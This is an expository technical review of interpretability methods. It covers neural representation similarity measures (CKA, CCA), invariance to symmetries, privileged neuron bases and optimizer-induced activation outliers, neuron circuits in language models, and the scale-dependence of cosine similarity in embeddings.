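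"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the measures on ten convolutional networks with the same architecture but different initial weights. For each layer of one network, it used each measure to find the most similar layer in another. With CKA, this was the corresponding layer in 99.3% of cases. With CCA, it was the corresponding layer in 1.4% or 10.6% of cases, depending on how the correlations are averaged. Guessing among nine layers would succeed 11% of the time.

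This is strong evidence for CKA on such networks, but not in general. In transformers, all the measures did much better than chance. On activations recorded just after a block added its result to the residual stream, the better version of CCA matched 95.2% of layers correctly, and linear CKA matched 73.6%.

CKA also conflicts with the requirement to ignore built-in symmetries. In a ReLU layer, these include positive rescalings of single neurons, which can change the CKA score. CKA scores for ReLU layers therefore depend on how training tends to scale the neurons, and not just on the functions the networks compute. A measure that ignored these rescalings as well as all rotations would have to ignore every invertible linear map, because rotations and single-axis rescalings combine into all such maps. For a ReLU layer, we can either keep the neurons as axes and ignore only permutations and rescalings,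 or ignore every invertible linear map.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives another argument against making a measure invariant to all invertible linear maps. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations, applies such a map and changes the network's behaviour. But the same argument would rule out ignoring the order of the neurons, because swapping two neurons also changes the behaviour if the next layer's weights stay the same. Few people would want a similarity score to depend on how the neurons are numbered. Whether a measure should ignore a change depends instead on whether later steps can undo it.

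### All invertible linear maps

A different standard comes from identifiability theory, which studies how far a model's outputs determine its internals. According to *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025), a measure should ignore exactly the transformations that leave the model's output probabilities unchanged. For the last layer of a language model, these are invertible linear maps.

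The proof is short. The model computes a final vector f(x) for the input x and scores each possible next token y by the dot product f(x)ᵀg(y), where g(y) is an output vector for that token. Adding the same number to all scores does not affect the probabilities, so only differences between scores matter. Choose a reference token y₀ and write g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀). If a second model, with f′ and g′ of the same dimension, gives the same probabilities, then

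f(x)ᵀg₀(y) = f′(x)ᵀg₀′(y) for all x and y.

Now take as many tokens as there are dimensions, choosing them so that their vectors g₀(y) are linearly independent. Make these vectors the columns of a matrix L, and form L′ from the second model in the same way. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and therefore

f(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀf′(x).

The matrix L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ is the same for every input, and it is invertible if the final vectors of the first model span the whole space. The proof needs more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2 satisfies this, with about 50,000 tokens and at most thousands of dimensions.

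The theorem is a strong argument against attaching meaning to angles in the last layer, since a model with the same outputs could have different angles there. But extending it to earlier layers is an open problem. The theorem also allows the two models to have any architecture, so it sets an upper limit on how much their final vectors can differ, which a given architecture may not reach. In a model that ends with RMSNorm, for example, the final vectors lie on an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes, and a general linear map would tilt it.

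CCA has the invariance that this standard requires, but it is also invariant to changes that the standard doesn't allow. In the theorem, if the final vectors change by a matrix A, the output vectors have to change by A⁻ᵀ. CCA compares the two sets separately, so it doesn't test whether the changes correspond in this way. Suppose two models have the same final vectors, but the second has output vectors twice as long. CCA gives a perfect match for both sets, although the second model's scores are twice as large and its predictions are more confident. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a measure that takes the two sets together and is zero only if the output probabilities agree.

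### Every reversible change

The coordinate-free programme in interpretability allows any smooth change of coordinates, including nonlinear ones such as a switch to polar coordinates, and the change can differ at each layer.

Very few properties of a layer stay the same under arbitrary changes of coordinates. Near any one input, a layer acts approximately like a matrix J, its Jacobian, which describes how small changes in the input affect the output. New coordinates before and after the layer turn J into BJA⁻¹, where A and B can be any invertible matrices. We can choose them so that the result has r ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, where r is the rank of J. The rank is therefore the only local property that does not depend on coordinates. Over larger regions, some topological properties are also independent of coordinates, such as whether the inputs that share an output form one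 connected piece or two.

Sparsity is not invariant to changes of coordinates, because a suitable choice of coordinates can make any layer look sparse. This is a serious problem for a field that relies on sparse dictionaries. To treat sparsity as evidence, researchers have to restrict the allowed changes again, perhaps using the data, the initial weights or the training process.

Mutual information, which measures the total statistical dependence between two variables, has the same weakness because invertible transformations don't change it. Kornblith and colleagues reject it as a way to compare layers. In a network whose layers are all invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input, so every pair gets the same score.

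Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, count only the information that a specified family of predictors can use. They define it as how much seeing the representation reduces the prediction error, measured by cross-entropy, of the best predictor in the family. If the family contains all linear predictors, invertible linear maps leave this quantity unchanged, but a nonlinear scrambling can change it. Two representations can therefore differ for a limited predictor and be equivalent for a more flexible one. On this view, no single group of transformations is the correct one, and the choice of predictor has to depend on the question being asked. One natural choice is the operation that the network applies next.

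### The network at hand

One can also reject the idea of redescription altogether. Training produces one set of weights, and the lengths and angles inside that network are facts about it, even if other weights would compute the same function. These facts can have practical consequences. In Kim's experiments, they affected which attention heads a standard method pruned.

Yao and colleagues accept this objection but say it changes what the claim is about. A property that changes under a built-in symmetry belongs to the weights and the process that produced them, not to the function. To claim that the property holds beyond one training run, a researcher has to show that it recurs across random seeds and runs, which Yao and colleagues say researchers rarely do.

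CKA fails as a measure of the function at a ReLU layer, but Kornblith and colleagues found that it succeeds in matching layers across seeds, which is the kind of evidence that a claim about training needs. A researcher can therefore reasonably use CKA to study what networks of a certain kind usually learn, but not to establish what a function requires of every network that computes it.

### A limit on linear invariance

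A measure can be invariant to so many transformations that it gives very different representations the same score. Kornblith and colleagues prove this for measures that are invariant to all invertible linear maps. Suppose we record n inputs in a layer with p dimensions, where p is at least n. If X and Y are any two n × p activation matrices with linearly independent rows, some invertible linear map turns X into Y, so the measure cannot distinguish them.

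- Add p − n rows to X so that all p rows are linearly independent, and call the resulting square matrix X′. Build Y′ from Y in the same way.
- Both matrices are invertible, so A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible too.
- By construction X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y.
- A measure s that ignores invertible linear maps therefore gives s(X) = s(XA) = s(Y).

In a two-neuron layer, one network gives the photograph of the small cat the activations (1, 0) and that of the small car (0, 1). Another network gives them (3, 1) and (3, 2), which point in nearly the same direction. An invertible linear map takes the first pair to the second, so the measure gives both networks the same score on these two photographs. With all four photographs, the scores can differ. The large cat's activations in the first network are twice the small cat's, and every linear map preserves this relation, so a network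 without it can get a different score.

Subtracting the mean does not help. The rows then sum to zero, so the first n − 1 rows determine the last one, and the proof works with as few as n − 1 dimensions.

The same algebra affects complexity measures based on whether a linear readout can recover a feature. If the n rows of X are linearly independent, the equation Xw = t has a solution for any list t of n target values, even random ones, so every feature looks easy to read. Testing the readout on new inputs helps show whether it recovers the feature or only fits those n values.

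The theorem is an objection to using such measures with too few samples, and how much it matters depends on the network. Some convolutional networks have more neurons in a layer than their training set has images. The residual stream of a language model typically has thousands of dimensions, but a researcher can record activations on millions of tokens, so the theorem need not apply there.

### The nonlinear representation dilemma

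With nonlinear maps, the problem can persist even when samples are plentiful. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a common test of whether a network implements a given algorithm in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. One of their tasks is to decide, given four vectors, whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. An algorithm for this could first determine whether each statement is true and then compare the results.

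The test looks for these intermediate results inside the network:

- A reversible alignment map transforms a layer's activations, and the researcher assigns some of the new coordinates to one intermediate result.
- The network processes one input. The researcher replaces the assigned coordinates with those from a second input, reverses the map and lets the network finish.
- The network passes if its output matches what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

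An optimiser adjusts the alignment map to make the network pass as often as possible. Interchange accuracy is the proportion of held-out examples on which the network passes.

The choice of maps determines the invariance of a score. If the score is the best result over all maps in a group, transforming the activations by a member of that group changes which map achieves the best result but leaves the score the same.

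When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps (rotations), interchange accuracy on trained networks fell sharply in the third layer. The drop seemed to show in which layers the intermediate results were easy to find. When they used small reversible neural networks as maps, the difference between layers disappeared. The most flexible maps also reached over 80% interchange accuracy on networks with random weights, which had never learned the task.

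They repeated the test on the Pythia language models, using a task in which the model must name the person who receives something. Flexible maps gave perfect accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, for any algorithm and any network, some alignment map fits one to the other. The assumptions include that the network solves the task and that no layer loses information about the input. The theorem therefore does not cover the random networks, for which the evidence is experimental. It also does not guarantee that an optimiser can find the map. One algorithm, which copies the first vector before computing the answer, stayed near 50% with every type of map. Further experiments suggested that even the flexible maps were too small to fit it.

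Researchers who allow only linear maps assume that networks store information linearly, so their test can miss information stored in other ways. Allowing arbitrary maps removes that assumption, but then researchers learn almost nothing about the network from a pass. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise between the two.

Their results suggest two ways of detecting an empty success. Accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences did not appear in the examples used to fit the map, but a map that has found a real intermediate result should work for new names too. The accuracy of linear maps also rose as the 410-million-parameter model trained, coming close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, while an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. This intuitively favours linear maps, but the researchers say they cannot justify the intuition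 formally.

### Requirements that are not symmetries

A measure that gives every network the same value is invariant under every transformation, so a useful measure must also respond to real differences, such as the one between trained and random networks. In experiments by Kornblith and colleagues, CKA was high between the early layers of networks trained on two different sets of photographs, and much lower between trained and untrained networks. Coherence scores for single features also need a random baseline. A high score on a random network is not always an error, because random layers can preserve a lot of information about the input, but it is a problem if the score is supposed to show what the network has learned.

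A measure should also be stable, so that tiny changes in the activations change the score only slightly. This is hard to combine with invariance under all invertible linear maps. Suppose the activations leave one direction of the space empty, and we add a feature there with strength ε. For any ε above zero, an invertible linear map can stretch that direction so that the feature has strength 1. An invariant measure must therefore give the same score for every ε above zero. The score either jumps as soon as the feature is added or does not change at all.

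A tiny change in activations can change their exact rank. For example, (1, 0) and (2, 0) span one dimension, but (1, 0) and (2, 0.001) span two. Counting only directions whose variance exceeds a set fraction of the largest removes this problem, but stretching directions by different amounts can then change the count, though it doesn't change exact rank. SVCCA similarly drops small components because they make CCA sensitive to noise, and so loses CCA's invariance to invertible linear transformations.

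Whether two networks with nearly the same outputs get nearly the same score also depends on how we measure the difference between their outputs. Nielsen and colleagues first used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is closely related to the usual training loss. They built pairs of models with very different final vectors, then lengthened the output vectors, which made both models more confident. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average CCA correlation between the final vectors stayed at or below 0.001. Labels with almost no probability under both models hardly affect the divergence, but the models' scores for those labels still constrain the geometry.

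Ordinary training also produced two image classifiers with similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a CCA correlation of only 0.55. In one, the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other between cars and horses. Their representations were unusually cramped because they had to fit ten classes into two dimensions. In separate experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

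Nielsen and colleagues (2026) prove that closeness between models does carry over to their representations when it is measured on centred scores instead of probabilities. The guarantee is weaker if the final vectors vary little in some direction. They then trained student models to imitate a teacher, using either the KL divergence or the difference in scores. On a synthetic task, both kinds of student classified 99.9% of examples correctly, but the CCA correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for students trained with the KL divergence and 0.999 for those trained on scores. On bird images, a linear readout could recover attributes such as crest colour from the students trained on scores, but did barely better than guessing among the 33 possible attributes for those trained with the KL divergence.

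## Do neurons form a special basis?

If we rotate a layer's activations and undo the rotation before the next step, the network's outputs stay the same. A score that drops under this change may be faulty, because it differs between two descriptions of the same network. But the drop may also reflect a real property of the network. If training tends to align features with neurons, other directions are less interpretable, and a measure unaffected by rotation would not detect this.

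### The rotation test

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single units of image classifiers with those that most strongly activated random directions in the same activation space. The image sets looked coherent in both cases. They concluded that there was "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of such units.

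Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested this claim with labelled images instead of visual impressions. They reasoned that if interpretable concepts lie in most directions, rotating a layer's basis should change which concepts appear but not how many, whereas if the neurons are special, the number should fall.

Their data set labels 1,197 visual concepts, from colours to whole scenes, and outlines most of them pixel by pixel. The method scores each channel of a convolutional network by how well it outlines a concept:

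- Find the threshold that the channel's activation exceeds at 0.5% of all image positions.
- Enlarge the channel's activation map to the size of the image and mark the region M above the threshold.
- Compare M with the region L that a concept occupies, using the intersection over union, IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|, with pixels counted over the whole data set.
- If the best IoU for any concept exceeds 0.04, count the channel as a detector of that concept.

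The threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If a channel marks 1,000 pixels and dogs occupy 1,000, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough for the channel to count as a dog detector. Changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts its channels detect, so two dog detectors count as one.

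Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation Q to the 256 channels of the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier they had trained to recognise places. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. They also tried partial rotations, written Q^α. A rotation in many dimensions consists of turns in separate planes, and Q^α reduces each turn to a fraction α of its full angle. For the 45-degree rotation of the cat-and-car layer, Q^0.5 is a turn of 22.5 degrees. Larger rotations left fewer unique detectors.

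Rotating the layer's activations did not change its power to discriminate between images, because undoing the rotation before the next layer restores the original outputs. Interpretability in this sense is therefore separate from how useful the activations are.

The score does not depend on the built-in symmetries of a ReLU layer. Renumbering the channels leaves the set of detected concepts unchanged. Multiplying a channel by a positive number multiplies its threshold by the same number, so the same pixels stay marked. A general rotation is not one of these symmetries, because undoing it takes an extra linear map that the architecture lacks. The 80% fall is therefore not a fault in the score.

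The test only compares neurons with random directions, though. A random direction in 256 dimensions gives each channel a weight of around 1/16, so it mixes many channels. Better directions than the neurons may well exist, and in CLIP, SAE atoms scored far higher for coherence than the best neuron. The score also depends on the list of concepts, since a channel that responds to something outside the list adds nothing to the score. When people judged the labels for the interpretable channels of AlexNet's fifth layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of those written by other people.

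Szegedy and colleagues could still be right about what they saw, because the top images for a random direction may have something in common without matching a labelled concept, and many random directions may pick out the same few concepts. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) cites findings on both sides but describes an emerging consensus that networks have at least some tendency to represent single concepts with individual neurons.

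### The role of the activation function

Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first was an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU to the output of each residual block. The second was a ResNet-50 they trained without this ReLU. The third was ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no activation function there.

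In the ordinary ResNet-50, the number of interpretable units fell as the rotation grew. In the modified ResNet-50 it stayed the same, and in ConvNeXt it rose. Because the two versions of ResNet-50 differ in whether a ReLU acts on the coordinates, the comparison suggests that the activation function makes neurons more interpretable than random directions, possibly because ReLU applies a cut-off to each neuron separately. If "cat" has its own neuron, a layer can suppress weak evidence for cats by lowering that neuron's bias, whereas if "cat" and "car" are spread over the same two neurons, each cut-off affects both.

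The networks without the ReLU also had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, so a rotation had fewer to remove. This also means that removing the ReLU did not simply spread the same detectors over other directions. ConvNeXt's increase after rotation is harder to explain. A rotation would make no difference if all directions were alike, so its neurons are unusual too, but they are less interpretable than random directions. A convolutional layer inside a block of the modified ResNet-50 showed the same pattern.

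The symmetries of ReLU also single out the axes mathematically. Godfrey and colleagues prove that if every permutation and positive rescaling maps a finite set of directions onto itself, the set can contain only the neuron axes and their opposites. With two neurons, rescaling takes (1, 1) to the directions of (1, 2), (1, 3) and so on, so a set that contains (1, 1) cannot be finite. Rescaling leaves the direction (1, 0) unchanged. If all rotations were allowed, no finite set of directions would qualify, because a rotation can take any direction to any other. The theorem doesn't show that training will put recognisable concepts on the axes. The evidence for that is experimental.

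### Comparing networks neuron by neuron

Each network may have special axes that other networks do not share. The stitching experiments by Godfrey and colleagues suggested that two training runs divide features among neurons differently, even if both favour the neuron axes. However, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found families of neurons shared across separately trained GPT-2 models.

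A measure of how far two networks share their axes must change under rotation. Godfrey and colleagues built two such measures for ReLU layers by modifying rotation-invariant ones.

One measure modifies Procrustes distance, which is the distance that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit another as closely as possible. The ReLU version allows only renumbering and rescaling of neurons. It divides each neuron's list of activations by the list's Euclidean length, finds the renumbering that gives the smallest distance δ, and assigns the score 1 − δ/(2√d) for d neurons. If we swap the neurons of the cat-and-car layer and triple the activations of one, the score against the original layer is 1. If we instead rotate the layer by 45 degrees, the score is 0.62, although the ordinary Procrustes distance is 0.

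Across 32 pairs of small convolutional networks, the ReLU version gave an average similarity of 0.62 at layer 3 and 0.44 at layer 10, while the version that allows rotations gave 0.77 and 0.51. Some increase is inevitable, because rotations include all renumberings. The networks remained quite different even after the best rotation, so a different choice of axes explains only part of the difference.

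The other measure modifies CKA, which compares inputs by the dot product of their activations. A dot product sums the products of matching coordinates, and a rotation leaves this sum unchanged. The ReLU version normalises each neuron, then keeps only the largest product. Before normalisation, the products for the small and large cat are 2 and 0 in the original coordinates, and 1 and 1 after the 45-degree rotation. The sum is 2 both times, but the largest product falls from 2 to 1.

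Like ordinary CKA, this version rated layers at the same depth as more similar. It also found later layers less similar between training runs. However, its theoretical basis is weaker. CKA normally requires a similarity function that behaves like a dot product in some space, and Godfrey and colleagues corrected their earlier claim that the largest product meets this requirement. They suggest replacing it with a function based on the sum of absolute differences between coordinates, which does meet the requirement and still depends on the axes.

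The ReLU version of CKA can compare layers of different widths, but the ReLU version of Procrustes distance pairs neurons one to one, so both layers need the same number of them. Soft matching removes this restriction by letting a neuron divide its weight among several partners. If layer A has n neurons and layer B has m, each neuron in A distributes a total weight of 1/n, and each neuron in B receives a total of 1/m. Soft matching uses the division that makes the matched neurons' activations as similar as possible. For example, a layer with one cat neuron and one car neuron perfectly matches a layer with two identical copies of each, because the cat neuron can give half its weight to each of its copies, and the car neuron can do the same. When the layers have equal numbers of neurons, the best division is a one-to-one matching. Renumbering the neurons does not affect the result, but rotating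 one layer generally does.

### Outliers in the residual stream

The architecture of a transformer with RMSNorm is symmetric under rotations of the residual stream, so it gives no single coordinate a special role. If features lay in random directions, each would contribute around 1/√d of its size to each of d coordinates, and no coordinate would stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that some coordinates do stand out in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached an absolute value above 6, far out in the tail of the distribution.

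They used kurtosis to detect such axes without choosing a threshold. The kurtosis of an activation vector whose coordinates x have mean μ and variance σ² is the average of (x − μ)⁴ divided by σ⁴. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like independent Gaussian numbers, and a sum of independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian. If every feature lies in a random direction, the activation vector's coordinates should therefore have the kurtosis of a Gaussian, which is 3. If instead 999 coordinates are 1 or −1 in about equal numbers and one is 100, the kurtosis is over 800.

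The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. Kurtosis above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a privileged basis could still give a kurtosis of 3 if its features had Gaussian strengths.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then looked for the cause:

- They replaced LayerNorm with a normaliser that treats all rotated coordinates alike. The outliers remained, and the tails were if anything heavier.
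- They rotated a trained model to test whether it depends on how computers round numbers in particular coordinates. Its loss barely changed.
- They trained a model in which a fixed rotation separated the stream from the coordinates in which the layers compute. Kurtosis in the stream was about 3, but the outliers reappeared in the coordinates used by the layers.
- They trained another model with a different rotation at every point where a layer reads or writes. Only small tails remained, mostly in early layers.

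Both models with built-in rotations performed as well as the ordinary one, so a transformer does not need outliers along common axes to work. The remaining possible cause of the outliers was Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients.

Adam's first step depends on the choice of axes because it moves every weight by about the same amount, whatever the size of that weight's gradient. For the gradient (2, 0.5), the step is proportional to (1, 1), leaving aside the minus sign. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.06, 1.77), and the step is again (1, 1). In the original coordinates, that step is (1.41, 0), which is a different update. Plain gradient descent would make the same update in both cases.

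Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, tested this directly on a model with 12 million parameters trained on children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, which treats all directions alike. The run without Adam took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so worse training doesn't explain its lack of outliers.

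In larger models, changing the optimiser was not enough. Park, Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters using the Muon optimiser (*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, 2025). Muon factors a gradient matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and Σ is diagonal, and uses UVᵀ as the update. If a rotation Q turns the gradient into QUΣVᵀ, the update becomes QUVᵀ, so it rotates with the coordinates.

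| Study | Training set-up | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Caples and Neuhaus | Adam | over 100 |
| Caples and Neuhaus | gradient descent with momentum | about 0 |
| Park and colleagues | Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Park and colleagues | Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Park and colleagues | the same, with a changed normaliser and extra embedding matrices | 0.04 |

The changed normaliser has one gain for all coordinates instead of one for each. The extra matrices spread out any outliers that arise in the embeddings, where Adam still acts on single coordinates. With all the changes, the model stayed free of outliers through a trillion tokens of training. In a shorter comparison on 100 billion tokens, it averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, and the Adam model averaged 41.5.

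The normaliser also matters apart from its gains. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, found outliers even with a normaliser that had no gains. When they removed the normalisers and stabilised training by other means, outliers shrank greatly, even though they still used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Adam's separate rescaling of each coordinate is therefore an important cause, but its effect depends on the rest of the design. He and colleagues also reduced outliers with SOAP, an optimiser that rotates gradients into another basis before rescaling them. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) reports a similar benefit outside language modelling. It also proves that in one small step, the main contribution to the growth of kurtosis is on average no larger with SOAP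 than with optimisers that rescale each coordinate separately.

The most extreme outliers are massive activations, which are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size and occur at a single token, often the first. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds. No two runs shared any of their three largest coordinates at that token. In one run, the final top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so. Training therefore makes some coordinates stand out, but which ones depends largely on chance.

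McClendon and colleagues also examined how these coordinates survive weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. The raw gradient pushed the relevant weights outward at a relative rate of about 0.0001, far below the decay rate of 0.01. But Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, which makes a small but steady gradient much larger, and after this division the push exceeded the decay.

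Outliers may still serve a purpose. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) studied models with 160 and 290 million parameters that had a separate, protected channel for their answer. The models rebuilt the massive activation inside that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the activation stronger, which the paper takes as evidence that massive activations have a function. Park and colleagues found that attention still concentrated on the first tokens in their model without outliers, which suggests that a network can serve at least some of the same purpose without such large values on a few coordinates.

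High kurtosis shows that the axes matter to training, but it doesn't show that each coordinate represents one thing. Massive activations barely change from one input to the next, so a coordinate that has them doesn't help distinguish cats from cars. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights to match doesn't change the function the model computes, so a score for a single stream coordinate describes one set of weights rather than the function. *QuaRot* uses such rotations to remove outliers from trained models, so that 4-bit numbers can represent the activations. Compressing Llama 2 70B this way increased its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by at most 0.47 points.

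### Circuits made of neurons

There is more reason to expect special axes in the hidden layer of an MLP block than in the residual stream, because a nonlinear function acts on each of the layer's neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these neurons are good units for tracing how a language model reaches an answer. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for a behaviour.

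The task was to make a verb agree with its subject. For example, the model had to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". To find a circuit, Arora and colleagues estimated how much each unit contributed to the model's preference for the right verb and kept the units with the largest contributions. They then set all other units to their average values and measured how much of the preference remained. They also removed the circuit and checked that the preference disappeared.

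Earlier studies used the output of an MLP block as the neuron baseline for SAEs. That output is a vector in the residual stream, where the architecture does not favor any particular axes. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden neurons instead, circuits became about 100 times smaller for the same performance. SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller, but the gap closed with RelP, a better method of estimating a unit's contribution that holds certain nonlinear factors constant while tracing the unit's effect. With RelP, about 200 hidden neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests.

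Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They selected 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. Changing just one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions.

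Each of RelP's estimates is a change in activation multiplied by a gradient, so it does not depend on the scale of a neuron's activations. If we double the activations and halve the neuron's outgoing weights, the change doubles and the gradient halves, which leaves the product the same. This also holds when the scaling factor is negative. The built-in symmetries of the model's gated MLPs therefore do not affect circuit size.

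Rotating a layer's activations would generally change the size of a circuit, although the total contribution would stay the same. Suppose a two-neuron layer has the change in activation (1, 0) and the gradient (2, 0). Multiplying these gives a contribution of 2 from the first neuron and 0 from the second. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate contributes 1, so a circuit needs both. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a random rotation would spread a concentrated contribution over many coordinates, so we should expect much larger circuits.

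Arora and colleagues compared hidden neurons with MLP outputs, attention outputs, the residual stream and SAEs, but not with a random rotation of the hidden neurons. The MLP's output is not such a rotation, because a matrix compresses the wider hidden layer into the narrower stream. The SAEs decomposed the outputs and the stream, so even the tie between neurons and SAE atoms comes from comparing activations at different points in the model. The results show that hidden neurons are a competitive choice for these tasks. Measuring how much of their advantage comes from the axes would require rotating the hidden activations, undoing the rotation before the output matrix, and searching for circuits again.

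It is also uncertain how far the result extends beyond selected tasks. Shilov and colleagues searched the same model for groups of neurons that work together across ten million varied prompts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, favours words that begin with a vowel when the previous word is "an". Removing these six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 between the model's original and altered predictions. Keeping the six, plus four neurons that are important on many kinds of prompt, and removing the other 86,006 neurons in those layers gave a median of only 0.053.

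Groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. A single group accounted for at least twelve layers on only 3.3%. On the remaining prompts, the computation may be spread over many neurons, or the search may have missed the right group. Shilov and colleagues examined only the last token of each prompt and, at each level of detail, assigned each neuron to a single group, so they do not treat 10.3% as an upper limit.

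## Do angles and distances between features mean anything?

Researchers often judge how closely two features are related by the angle between their directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Rotating the activation space doesn't change cosines, but stretching it more in some directions than in others can. At some of the places where activations are read, the network's weights can compensate for such stretching so that its outputs stay the same.

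### What stretching does to an angle

The vectors u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1) have a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Stretching the second axis tenfold turns v into (1, 10) and leaves u unchanged, so the cosine falls to 0.10. Stretching the first axis instead gives (10, 0) and (10, 1), with a cosine of 0.995. The choice of units for the two axes can therefore make u and v look almost unrelated or almost identical.

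A rotation Q cannot do this, because QᵀQ is the identity and so (Qu)ᵀ(Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = uᵀv. A vector's squared length is its dot product with itself, so lengths survive too. With a general invertible matrix D, the dot product becomes uᵀDᵀDv. Cain writes G for DᵀD, which makes the cosine in the new coordinates

uᵀGv / √(uᵀGu · vᵀGv).

The matrix G defines an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines all lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is the case where G is the identity. Computing a cosine therefore means choosing an inner product, even if it is just the dot product in the original coordinates. The choice can give two independent vectors u and v any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees, because some invertible linear map takes any two independent vectors to any other two. Distances and nearest neighbours also depend on G.

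### Embeddings with a free scale

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studied this problem in recommender systems, which learn an embedding vector for each user and each item. The data matrix X has one row per user and one column per item, and records who consumed what. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where A and B each have one row per item and k columns. The rows of XA are the user embeddings and the rows of B are the item embeddings. The dot product of a user's embedding and an item's embedding predicts that user's interest in the item.

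There are two common training objectives. Both add a penalty on large weights, with strength λ, to the prediction error:

- Product penalty: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
- Separate penalties: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

With the product penalty, the objective depends on A and B only through the product ABᵀ. Multiplying a column of A by ten and dividing the same column of B by ten leaves the objective unchanged, so the scale of each latent dimension is free. Separate penalties on XA and B fix that scale. If a dimension contributes a to ‖XA‖² and b to ‖B‖², multiplying its column of A by d and dividing its column of B by d makes its penalty d²a + b/d², which is smallest when the two parts are equal. Only rotations remain free, and they don't affect cosines.

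A case with two items shows how much the free scale matters. Suppose that the best product ABᵀ has 0.5 on its diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere, so that consuming one item raises the predicted interest in the other by 0.4. Several choices of B give this product, each with a matching A:

| First item | Second item | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 |
| (0.67, 0.22) | (0.67, −0.22) | 0.80 |
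| (0.64, 0.07) | (0.64, −0.07) | 0.98 |

All three models make identical predictions for every user. More generally, when k equals the number of items, Steck and colleagues show that one optimal solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero, making each item similar only to itself. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, with 50 latent dimensions. Three reasonable scalings of the same solution produced very different similarities between items.

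Separate penalties make the cosines unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity. Earlier experiments also found that models trained with the product penalty predict held-out data better. One remedy is to compute cosines between the rows of XABᵀ, the model's predictions, which do not depend on how the product splits into A and B.

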